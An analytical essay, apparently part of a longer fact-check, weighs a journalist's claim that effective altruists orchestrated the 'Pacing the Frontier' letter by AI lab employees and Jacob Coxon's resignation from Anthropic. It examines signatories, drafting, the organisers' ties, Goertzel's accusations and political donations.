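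Opponents of a slowdown can fairly complain about a letter that even its admirers consider deliberately ambiguous. But the ambiguity also weakens Wang's use of the letter, because if people with opposite views on a slowdown could sign it, nobody can count its signatures as support for one. Soares's complaint also shows that prominent people in AI safety disagreed in public over how much to ask for, which counts at least somewhat against the idea of a single coordinated movement.

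### Who signed

Wang writes that 1,300 employees from "each of the U.S.'s frontier labs" signed on 28 July, but the total that day was lower. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,134 entries, the same number that Stan reported. The count on the letter's website later stood at 1,171, and Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the next day. By 2 August the software developer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324. Wang's figure is a fair rounding of this later total, but the date is wrong.

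The claim about "each" of the labs is also too strong. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns what remains of Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

Anthropic employees made up almost half of the list that akrolsmir saved, with 533 entries. OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and a handful of people worked at other companies, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The website named 867 of the signatories and listed only an employer for the other 267.

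Many of them were senior:

- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer.
- **Google:** Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment.
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research.
- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann.

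The technology site Notebookcheck also reported that the signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Jacob Coxon was on the list by the first evening. Wang treats his resignation from Anthropic as another part of the campaign.

Astral Codex Ten reported that several of the best-known executives were not among the signatories on the first day: Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg promoted a different answer to the dangers of AI that same day, giving everyone access to a "personal superintelligence", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

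The signatories were a small minority of the workforce. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each lab's signatures that evening by its employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough, since LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable headcount and some Google signatories work outside DeepMind. But with about one employee in 25 signing, a committed minority could have supplied most of the names. Many effective altruists work at these labs, as Forlini reported, so some of that minority surely belongs to the movement.

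The number of signatories involved in EA is unknown. A researcher could estimate it by checking a random sample of the named signatories for signs of involvement, and could then compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. A large difference would show that the letter appealed mainly to people in the movement, but not why they signed, because people who already worry about AI are more likely both to join EA and to sign such a letter. It is also harder to explain the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta as recruits to someone else's cause, since they run research at companies that finance the opposition to AI safety groups.

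The letter may also have revealed existing opinion more than it changed any. Mowshowitz was encouraged partly because it showed that so many lab employees would sign such a request. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Many employees may have held this view privately without knowing how many of their colleagues and competitors shared it. If so, the organisers supplied a website and a sentence to sign for people who were already concerned.

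### Who wrote it, and when

The best evidence about the drafting comes from Altman, who told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios. The later Axios article on competing AI manifestos specifically credits OpenAI researchers. The difference matters somewhat, because researchers can help write a petition as private citizens, while a company that edits its employees' petition is doing something closer to lobbying. In both accounts, people at OpenAI contributed to the text, so Guidelight and Encode did not dictate it to the labs.

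OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on the day it appeared, so they had probably seen it beforehand. Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI systems that build their successors. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on how to do so. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

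A small team also managed the list of signatories. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon reported signing under a real name until the "PTF people decided it's cooler if I'm roon". The edit was trivial, but it shows that someone other than the signatories handled presentation, as expected for a letter of this size.

OpenAI's involvement has encouraged a theory nearly opposite to Wang's, that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and used AI safety groups as figureheads so that it would look more grassroots and raise fewer antitrust questions. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to hold back, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also mentioned antitrust as an obstacle to any slowdown. The theory would explain why Altman did not sign and why Amodei's name was missing when the letter first went up. Astral Codex Ten puts its probability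 at about 30%, with no other evidence for it. But Amodei may have delayed signing to avoid putting pressure on his employees, or the organisers may not have told him about the letter until it was public.

If the theory is right, AI companies made a hidden joint plan and the nonprofits were their cover. Wang's network includes unnamed "industry leaders", so the two accounts partly overlap, but they differ on who was using whom. The public evidence fits either account about as well as it fits an ordinary coalition in which employees, companies and nonprofits each wanted the letter for their own reasons.

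Neither the organisers nor the labs appear to have said publicly when drafting began. That date is the most important missing fact for judging Wang's word "premeditated", and there are only clues to it.

The strongest evidence that work on the letter began before 21 July is its text, which never mentions the break-in at Hugging Face. A letter written in response to the break-in would probably have mentioned it. The letter concerns automated AI research, the subject Anthropic had raised on 4 June when it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The organisers also had to settle the wording with people at OpenAI, collect more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies and obtain two corporate endorsements, which is a lot to do in seven days.

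The break-in could still have prompted the letter. The text has fewer than 200 words, and signatures can come in quickly when people are alarmed, as 190 did between the first evening and 2 August. The organisers also had a reason not to mention the break-in, because they wanted OpenAI's staff to sign and its management not to object. But it looks somewhat more likely that people were already preparing the letter and that the break-in added urgency and signatures.

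That would fit Wang's claim that advocates used the incident, in the same weak sense that Lieu and Obernolte did. It would fit poorly with the article's description of the letter as "orchestrated in the aftermath" of the incident. There is also no sign that the organisers had a finished letter and were waiting for something to go wrong before releasing it.

### How open the two nonprofits were

Wang's quoted phrase, "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", apparently comes from the letter's website, which the same passage links to. If so, the organisers disclosed the groups' support themselves and Wang repeated it. Others had also noticed the groups' involvement by then. Astral Codex Ten's author congratulated both by name in a passage written on the day the letter came out, and Notebookcheck reported that the two groups had organised the letter.

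This is open organising, but it leaves reasonable questions unanswered. "Organizational support" could mean anything from paying for a website to recruiting the first hundred signatories. It is also unclear whether lab employees approached the nonprofits or the nonprofits approached them. A letter that employees started and asked Guidelight to host would be very different from one that Guidelight started and asked employees to sign, even with the same credit at the bottom.

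Wang accepts that both groups are "independent" of the labs, but argues that they are not independent of EA. A reader who saw the two names on the website would have had to look up Page Hedley's past and Encode's donors. But few open letters include their organisers' career histories, and Wang found Encode's donors listed on Encode's own website.

Wang connects Encode to effective altruism through its funding, but connects Guidelight to it through its two leaders' past jobs, forum posts and donations. Guidelight's funding would be more useful evidence. A grant from Coefficient Giving to Guidelight, if there was one, would show more about who supported the letter than anything Hedley did in 2016.

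### The ties, one by one

A direct tie to EA here means that the person or group took part in the movement, worked for an organisation close to it, or took money from one of its usual funders. An indirect tie runs through another organisation. Wang is the source for everything in the table except the row on Adler's job.

| Reported tie | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley's account on the EA Forum | Since 2015 | Direct |
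| Hedley's talk at EA Global | 2016 | Direct |
| Hedley's post as a director at Longview Philanthropy | 2024–25 | Direct |
| FTX Future Fund money for Longview | No later than November 2022 | Indirect |
| Hedley's advisory role at the Forecasting Research Institute | Current | Indirect |
| Adler's job at the Roots of Progress Institute | Before Guidelight | Probably mistaken |
| Jason Crawford's allegiance to EA | None given | Unsupported |
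| Encode's money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | None given | Direct |

Hedley's own history is the strongest part of the case. The forum account has the handle "mhpage", and the web address for the 2016 talk gives the speaker's name as Michael Page. Wang should have explained why these belong to someone called Page Hedley, though the names are close enough that they very probably refer to one person who has changed the form of the name. If so, Hedley has been close to the movement for about a decade.

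Hedley's job at Longview is also part of that history. Wang found it on his LinkedIn page and treats Longview as one of several "core EA organizations". Wang also mentions $17.9 million that Longview received from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which mainly associates Hedley with a convicted fraudster. The fund had stopped making grants more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. Some of the money may still have been in Longview's accounts when he arrived, but this would have no bearing on a letter that a different organisation supported in 2026.

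The Forecasting Research Institute's connection is more distant. It gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but an adviser to a research group does not usually answer to the group's donors. The institute's EA Forum account is even weaker evidence, because anyone who wants effective altruists to read their research has a reason to open one.

Wang writes that Steven Adler "worked at" the Roots of Progress Institute before founding Guidelight, but has most likely mistaken a fellowship for employment. The institute, which runs writing programmes such as a "Blog-Building Intensive", lists Adler among its fellows. Adler's profile there, Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*, mentions four years at OpenAI, including time leading the team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and then independent research and writing. It mentions no staff job at the institute. MATS's *Steven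 Adler*, a profile at a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also describes Adler as an independent researcher.

Adler's years at OpenAI are more relevant to the letter than the fellowship is. Someone who has led teams at a frontier lab knows many people there, and can ask them to sign a letter or hear from them that they want to. This would help explain how a little-known nonprofit came to support a petition by lab employees without any help from effective altruism. Adler has also been open about the subject, and the profile's essays include one on the questions that OpenAI's investigation of the break-in left unanswered. Wang's other evidence about Adler is a political donation in April.

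Wang calls Jason Crawford, the institute's founder, a "fellow effective altruist" but gives no source. The institute's public programmes concern writing, medicine and human progress, and nothing in them identifies it as an EA organisation. Crawford may have friends or readers in the movement, as many people who write about technology in San Francisco do, but without a statement from him or a record of membership, the label is only Wang's assertion. If it is wrong, Crawford does not link Adler to EA, and even if it is right, taking part in a writing programme does not commit anyone to its founder's views.

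For Encode, Wang cites two of the group's listed supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's support is a financial tie, but a name on a list of supporters doesn't show the grant's size, date or purpose.

Hedley, Adler and Encode do not appear to have replied publicly to the article. Their silence should not count against them, because people often ignore accusations in small publications. But without a reply, outsiders don't yet know how Guidelight would describe its part in the letter.

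### How much a tie is worth

The earlier figure of 80% for the share of AI safety nonprofits that would have a tie to effective altruism even without a hidden plan was invented. The real share may rise. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Some of that money would probably go to AI safety groups.

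By Bayes' rule, finding a tie multiplies the odds of a hidden plan by this ratio:

(chance of a tie if there is a hidden plan) ÷ (chance of a tie if there is none)

The top number cannot be more than 100%, so the ratio cannot be more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A reader who started at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, would end at odds of at most 1.25 to 9, or about 12%.

Wang's article lists several ties, and a long list feels much stronger than a single item, but the eight rows of the table are not independent. Someone who joins the EA Forum in 2015 is much more likely than a stranger to speak at an EA conference in 2016 and later work for a grantmaker the movement trusts. Once a reader knows that Hedley has long been involved, each further sign of it adds little. The rows about Adler's job and Crawford's beliefs should not count at all unless someone finds better evidence for them. If all eight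 rows were correct and independent, and each multiplied the odds by 1.25, together they would multiply the odds by about 6 and raise the reader's probability from 10% to 40%. Treating Guidelight and Encode as two independent cases, which is still generous, gives a multiplier of at most 1.56 and a final probability of about 15%.

The 80% figure may be unfair to Wang, because it covers ties of any kind and Hedley's is unusually close. Suppose that only 30% of ordinary AI safety nonprofits have a leader with such a long history in the movement, and that 60% of those in a hidden EA plan would have one. Finding such a leader would then double the odds of a hidden plan, raising its probability from 10% to 18%. These percentages are also invented, but anyone could estimate the first by taking a sample of AI safety nonprofits and running the same searches of LinkedIn, the EA Forum and conference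 programmes that Wang ran for Guidelight. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether Guidelight's leaders are unusual for their field.

A finding is stronger evidence of a secret plan if honest campaigns would almost never produce it. One example would be an email from early July in which an organiser suggests holding the letter back until an AI system causes an accident. Most secret plans would not leave such an email where a reporter could find it, but if 20% did and only 0.2% of honest campaigns did, the email would multiply the odds of a secret plan by 100. A reader who had put the probability at 10% should then raise it to about 92%. A grant agreement that paid Guidelight for the letter and required it to conceal the donor would be similarly damaging, as would instructions telling lab employees to hide who had recruited them.

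A reporter could get evidence like this if it existed. By the first evening, 867 people had signed the letter by name, and most of them presumably got a message asking them to sign. Anyone who got one could say who sent it and when.

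## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. On 8 September, six weeks later, he resigned and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quoted him as saying they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. In a longer extract in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express the same fear in private.

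Wang names the resignation as the third event that effective altruists managed to "instrumentalize". That word could cover anything from sharing Coxon's thread to arranging his departure. There is good evidence that allies spread the thread and that one of them had encouraged Coxon to leave, but no public evidence that anyone directed him.

### What Coxon objected to

According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that safety work can't withstand that pressure. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own to build such systems. He was leaving the industry and called on other staff at the labs to rethink their work, according to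 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

The next day Coxon gave an interview to TIME, which Booth (2026) wrote up in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* and The Bhutanese reprinted. He said he had left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that things were "not under control", not because of any single breakthrough. He cited publicly known examples, namely the run of mathematical problems that AI had recently solved and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that AI would speed up AI research as it had mathematics, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

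Coxon revealed no secret, and he rejects the label of whistleblower. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that racing is itself irresponsible, which seems to be the case.

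Coxon also gave up money. AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, which employees own only after staying for a set period. Coxon told Mills that this period was six months at Anthropic, and he left after four. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing in history, so the equity might have been worth a lot, though Mills gives no figure. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said, responding to the theory that AI companies stir up fear for profit.

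Coxon still has equity in OpenAI. In principle that gives him a reason to damage a rival, but he criticised both companies in the same sentence, and a slowdown enforced by governments would probably lower the value of his OpenAI stake. The forfeited equity is decent evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't indicate whether he acted alone, because people in an organised campaign can also be sincere and make sacrifices for it.

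### From school to the labs

*Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile, traces Coxon's worry about AI to his schooldays in Oxford, when he read *Superintelligence*. In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. Coxon won a silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and a bronze the year after. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and graduated in 2020, just as OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model he calls "the 'wow' moment".

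Coxon then joined London's rationalists, a loose community whose members try to reason more carefully and often worry about AI. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism but is distinct from it. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and events venue, and worked for a time in commodity trading, where he applied statistical models to energy prices. An acquaintance remembered him constantly comparing careers to find the best one.

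Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Gizmodo lists GPT-4o among his projects. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave but was not alarmed at first, because he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did.

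Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. The July disclosures followed, and in late August METR's report showed that the Hugging Face break-in was worse than people had understood. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and thought about moving into safety research, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

Coxon seems to have known the argument for danger since his teens, thought for most of his career that it could wait, and changed his mind over one summer. This history doesn't fit the idea that he was a contented programmer who suddenly became afraid, or an activist who spent three years waiting for a chance to strike. Most of this account comes from Coxon himself, through journalists, and people often make their reasons neater in hindsight. But he signed the July letter, so he was publicly concerned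 at least six weeks before he resigned.

### Hubinger's reply

Much of the thread's force came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

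Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, according to a part of his reply that NDTV carried but many reports left out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. The 10% is his personal estimate, and nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions. But it made the thread much harder to dismiss as a disappointed employee's complaint. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said the warning became "vastly more explosive" with his backing.

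Hubinger also confirmed that people inside the labs hold these fears, the one claim in the thread that outsiders could not easily check. He was still an employee, so he risked more by writing this than Coxon did by repeating it after leaving.

### What Coxon planned, and who helped

Coxon discussed his exit with "many" colleagues before leaving, he said in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo and Lambert (2026), *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. On the day he left, he told colleagues over Slack that he feared human extinction without global coordination, then posted the thread from a park bench in San Francisco.

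Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known campaigner and former OpenAI colleague, had urged Coxon towards the decision on a walk through the Berkeley campus. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI progress runs out of control. He was among the people who shared the thread within minutes of its appearance. Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, released an interview with him the same day.

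These facts are the best support for the view that the resignation was part of a campaign. Coxon's X account had fewer than 100 followers, so almost nobody would have seen the thread in its first hour unless people with larger audiences shared it. Coxon may have picked 8 September to match the podcast, or the timing may be a coincidence. METR's report had come out less than two weeks earlier, which gave him a reason of his own to act in early September. He could settle the question of timing by saying when he chose the date and whether he knew about the interview.

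Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told AI safety advocates about the plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. He thinks the request could have reached prominent politicians, and links to a post by Senator Bernie Sanders. Lambert presents this as a guess. He calls the episode "an opportunistic media coordination" and says that it does not amount to a conspiracy.

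The times of the posts bear on the guess about Sanders. X builds the moment of posting into each post's identification number, and the numbers in Lambert's links give this sequence:

- 8 September, 5:04 p.m. in San Francisco: Coxon posts the thread.
- 6:27 p.m.: Hubinger backs him.
- 9 September, 11:14 a.m. in Washington: Sanders posts.

Sanders posted 15 hours after Coxon, on the next working morning, when the thread was already famous. He had long called for AI regulation and needed no private request to comment on it. Fortune reported that he also promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He was clearly using the resignation to promote a cause, and he did so in public. Hubinger's 83-minute delay in replying proves little about whether he knew in advance, since a colleague could have replied within an hour without advance knowledge or waited longer despite having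 it.

No public account appears to name anyone who drafted or edited the thread, or who introduced Coxon to the Journal. Coxon spoke to TIME and Axios on 9 September but did not answer messages from the Associated Press, which suggests that no professional press team was at work. A publicist would probably have answered such a widely published news agency, but Coxon, who had just received thousands of messages, might not have.

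Kokotajlo's encouragement deserves the most weight, because it came before the resignation and from someone with a stake in the cause. But urging a friend to resign is persuasion, and direction would require more, such as a promise of money or a job, a date set by someone else, or a text that an organisation had approved. The day after he left, Coxon said he hoped to do work "in that vein", referring to the AI Futures Project, but wasn't sure what it would look like, whereas people who resign as part of an arrangement usually know what they will do next.

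### Goertzel's argument

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, made a separate and more sweeping accusation on 15 September, six weeks before Wang's article. In his summary, a "long-time AGI doomer invades Big Tech" and then picks the moment for a public attack with help from an effective altruist network. Goertzel accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher and that his fear seems sincere. He objects that Coxon held his views before he worked on a frontier model, and that reporters left this out.

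| What Goertzel claims | Evidence beyond his essay | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021 | *Who is Jacob Coxon* reports that he lived there | Connection supported, fellowship not checked |
| Newspeak House took money from two EA funds | None given, and Goertzel writes "reportedly" | Unconfirmed |
| Coxon received $20,159 from Good Ventures in 2022 | The Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings | Unconfirmed |
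| 80,000 Hours advised people to join the labs and change them from within | Many effective altruists did take jobs there | Plausible, with no known link to Coxon |
| Coxon plans to go into advocacy | Coxon said so to TIME | Confirmed |

The scholarship would be the most direct tie, because it would mean money from the main EA donors went to Coxon personally. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also fund Coefficient Giving. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits' finances. Goertzel himself calls the exact sum "online gossip", because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. He is more certain that the programme existed and spent millions.

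The foundation's full 2022 tax return, with its attachments, should show whether Coxon was listed as a grant recipient. Private foundations in the United States have to make their returns public, and the form asks for a list of grants. Until someone produces the return, the claim that he was paid is second-hand. If it is accurate, Coxon once asked an EA donor for support and got it. That would not show that he owed the donor anything four years later, and $20,159 is a small sum next to what frontier labs pay their researchers.

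Newspeak House is weaker evidence. It calls itself a college of political technology, and Goertzel argues that people go there to change politics, not to learn how to train models. That is fair but incomplete, because its residents and visitors went on to many kinds of work. One was Logan Graham, who advised Boris Johnson when Johnson was prime minister and now runs Anthropic's tests of national security risks. Even if two EA funds gave the house money, that would be little evidence of what any one resident believed.

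The accusation of infiltration rests on career advice from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want to do good. Goertzel suggests that Coxon followed it by taking a job at a lab in order to change the lab from inside. Pretraining is an odd choice for that purpose, because it makes models more capable, which someone who fears advanced AI would want to slow down. Most of the well-known researchers who had quit with public warnings came from safety teams, where a worried person would more naturally go. Working on capabilities did make Coxon a more impressive defector, but it would be strange to plan to spend three years speeding up the thing one fears for the sake of a single dramatic exit. DePue's account of Coxon as an ordinary researcher also fits poorly with such a plan.

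Goertzel is more convincing about the early coverage. The TIME interview covered Coxon's work and his reasons but not the rationalists or Newspeak House, so a reader could easily have taken him for a technician with no previous opinions. Two days after Goertzel's essay, the Journal's profile ran in syndication as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). It described Bostrom's book, the rationalist years and Newspeak House, which Coxon would not have discussed with a national newspaper if he were hiding his background. He has also said that he identifies with rationalist thinking, though not with some habits associated with the community, such as veganism and polyamory.

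### Whether an earlier belief spoils a warning

Goertzel's central point is that Coxon already viewed the labs from a doomer's perspective. Even if he did, that doesn't show he was insincere. A nurse who has campaigned for patient safety, takes a job at a hospital and later resigns over conditions on the wards may be honest, and may have chosen the job because of the same concern. Coxon's earlier views also don't show that anyone coordinated his resignation, since people often act on strong beliefs without being told to.

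An earlier fear of AI does reduce how much others can learn about the labs from a researcher's resignation. In an invented example, a researcher with no such fear might have a 10% chance of resigning in alarm from a reckless lab and a 1% chance of resigning from a careful one, so a resignation multiplies the odds that the lab is reckless by 10. For a researcher who was frightened from the start, the chances might be 30% and 20%, so the multiplier is only 1.5. Readers who had assumed Coxon was the first kind of researcher learned from Goertzel that the resignation was weaker evidence than they had thought.

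How much less depends on how frightened Coxon was when he joined, and the signs are mixed. He had read Bostrom and may have taken money meant for people who wanted to protect the long-term future. But he then worked on pretraining for three years and did not follow the safety researchers who left OpenAI, which suggests he was not prone to panic.

Coxon's more important claim was that the people who build AI are privately afraid of it. Whether that is true doesn't depend on what he read at school, and Hubinger's reply is better evidence for it than anything in Coxon's history.

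### Why this thread spread

The Bhutanese's copy of the TIME interview says the post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, and Mills put the figure at more than 115 million by the evening of 9 September. The Associated Press report in Fortune refers to 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The audience was still very large. Within days, Altman and Amodei had also called for a slower pace.

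Coxon told the Journal that the reaction went beyond anything he had prepared for. Lambert believes him, writing that Coxon was "totally unaware" of what was coming. This is compatible with the exclusive, since Coxon could have expected a newspaper story and a few days of argument without expecting the attention of half the world's governments. Lambert's judgment is also useful because he disagrees with Coxon about nearly everything else. He considers human extinction from AI too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks that people at the labs lose touch with ordinary opinion, and expects human bottlenecks to keep AI from improving itself as fast as Coxon fears. He still concludes that Coxon acted genuinely and with good intentions.

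According to Lambert, warnings about AI risk had little effect for years because the public was not receptive to them. That changed in 2026 with the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the next warning spread widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also asked why this warning caught on when so many earlier ones had not.

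Joe Benton, who had been on the British Olympiad team with Coxon, quit Anthropic's safety team in August, weeks before Coxon resigned from the company. Benton wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines smarter than any human and that humanity might not survive. Coxon posted the same message on the same platform, but only his resignation became a worldwide story. If a network could produce 100 million views at will, it is hard to see why it would have passed over Benton, a safety researcher with a better claim to expertise.

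The comparison is also weak evidence against Lambert's view. Benton left after the Hugging Face disclosure, when a resignation should already have been fairly likely to attract attention. But by 8 September METR had published its report, and Coxon, unlike Benton, had a newspaper exclusive, had forfeited a stake in the company, and had the support of Anthropic's alignment lead within 83 minutes. Luck also matters, because a few posts on any platform get most of the attention and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

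How much allies can do for a post depends on how readily strangers share it. Suppose each round of sharing brings in 90% as many new views as the round before. If allies supply the first million views, the post dies out at 10 million in total, and they would need to supply 10 million for it to reach 100 million. If each round instead brings in 110% as many, a post that starts with a million views passes 100 million after 26 rounds, and one that starts with 100,000 does so after 49. Kokotajlo and other allies plausibly supplied the early rounds, and without them the thread might have stayed with Coxon's few dozen followers. But a post that reaches 100 million views has almost certainly gained more views with each round, which depends on what strangers do when they see it.

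### Coxon in November

On 9 November, eleven days after Wang's article appeared, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford in a public conversation with the political scientist Rob Reich. Grayson (2026) reported the event in the Stanford Daily article *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. Coxon called for political activism to make governments slow AI down. This went further than his request in September, when he told TIME that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement.

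His main proposal was to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI. The chips that train new models can also run existing ones, so companies could keep selling their current models while new ones arrived more slowly. To enforce the limit, governments would monitor how chips were used, and either an existing organisation or a new international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would verify compliance. Coxon hoped that researchers would use the extra time to work on alignment.

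This is a government-imposed slowdown, so Wang would be right to count Coxon among its advocates. Coxon had also become more critical of his former employers. In September he praised the open debate inside Anthropic, but at Stanford he said the labs paid only "lip service" to slowing down, to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers.

Much of what he said would have dismayed anyone trying to manage his message. He called political activism "kind of cringe" and agreed that he would ideally prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve the problem. He thought most of the public opposed AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. He told technically minded students that they had about a year left to contribute at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic, even though he had urged the labs' staff to rethink their work.

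Coxon also said that people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote *AI 2027* had privately discussed whether a coup by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. The remark is hearsay, and discussing such a question is very different from wanting a coup. But it helped critics of Kokotajlo's group, whose members helped write *AI 2027* and are most often cast as Coxon's handlers. After the event, Coxon said that people needed to "start publicly freaking out more" and that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

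## Political donations linked to Anthropic and the spending on the other side

Wang writes that Lieu and Obernolte "accepted political donations from Anthropic", and connects Steven Adler of Guidelight to the company through a gift to a political committee. Both claims are based on real payments, but those to the two congressmen were small, and Anthropic says it barred recipients from spending its largest gifts on elections.

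### What Lieu and Obernolte received

US law forbids companies to give money to federal candidates. When OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, ranks a company among a candidate's contributors, it adds up gifts from the company's political action committee (PAC), its employees and owners, and their immediate families. A high rank for Anthropic therefore means that its employees, its owners or their families gave money, directly or through the PAC.

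Anthropic formed its PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees can voluntarily give up to $5,000 a year each and that the PAC planned from the start to support both parties. By 1 December it had given $198,250 to 81 candidates, 43 Republicans and 38 Democrats, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. Lieu, Obernolte and 23 others each received $3,500.

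Lieu's campaign had taken in $1,909,642 for the election cycle by 30 June, according to Ted Lieu for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Obernolte's had taken in $1,468,728 by the same date, according to Jay Obernolte for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). A $3,500 gift is about 0.2% of either total.

In an earlier filing, Jay Obernolte for Congress also listed personal gifts of $7,000 each from two Anthropic employees on 1 May, the legal maximum for a primary and general election combined. That brings the campaign's total from Anthropic's people to at least $17,500, or about 1.2% of its receipts. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money from the cryptocurrency and AI industries, counted $21,800 in donations to Lieu from donors linked to either industry, about 1.5% of the total it recorded for Lieu. Its count may miss donations from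 some ordinary employees.

Wang's rankings could be accurate even though the donations behind them made up only about one percent of each campaign's funds. An established corporate PAC may give a candidate at most $10,000 across a primary and a general election, so two employees who each give the individual maximum will put their company above any rival that gives only through its PAC.

Cryptocurrency PACs spent $106,346 supporting Lieu in the June primary, about 30 times what AnthroPAC gave. By Wang's reasoning, Lieu would owe far more to the crypto industry than to Anthropic.

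### From Adler's donation to Anthropic

Adler's gift went to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that supports Democrats who favour AI safeguards. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists it as $10,000, and Wang dates it to 22 April. That is about 0.05% of the $20.74 million the committee had raised by the end of September.

Wang correctly says that most of the committee's money came from a 501(c)(4). That nonprofit, Public First Action, gave $15.4 million, or 74% of the total. Wang calls it "Public First", which is the name of a separate super PAC in the same network that gave the committee another $4.05 million.

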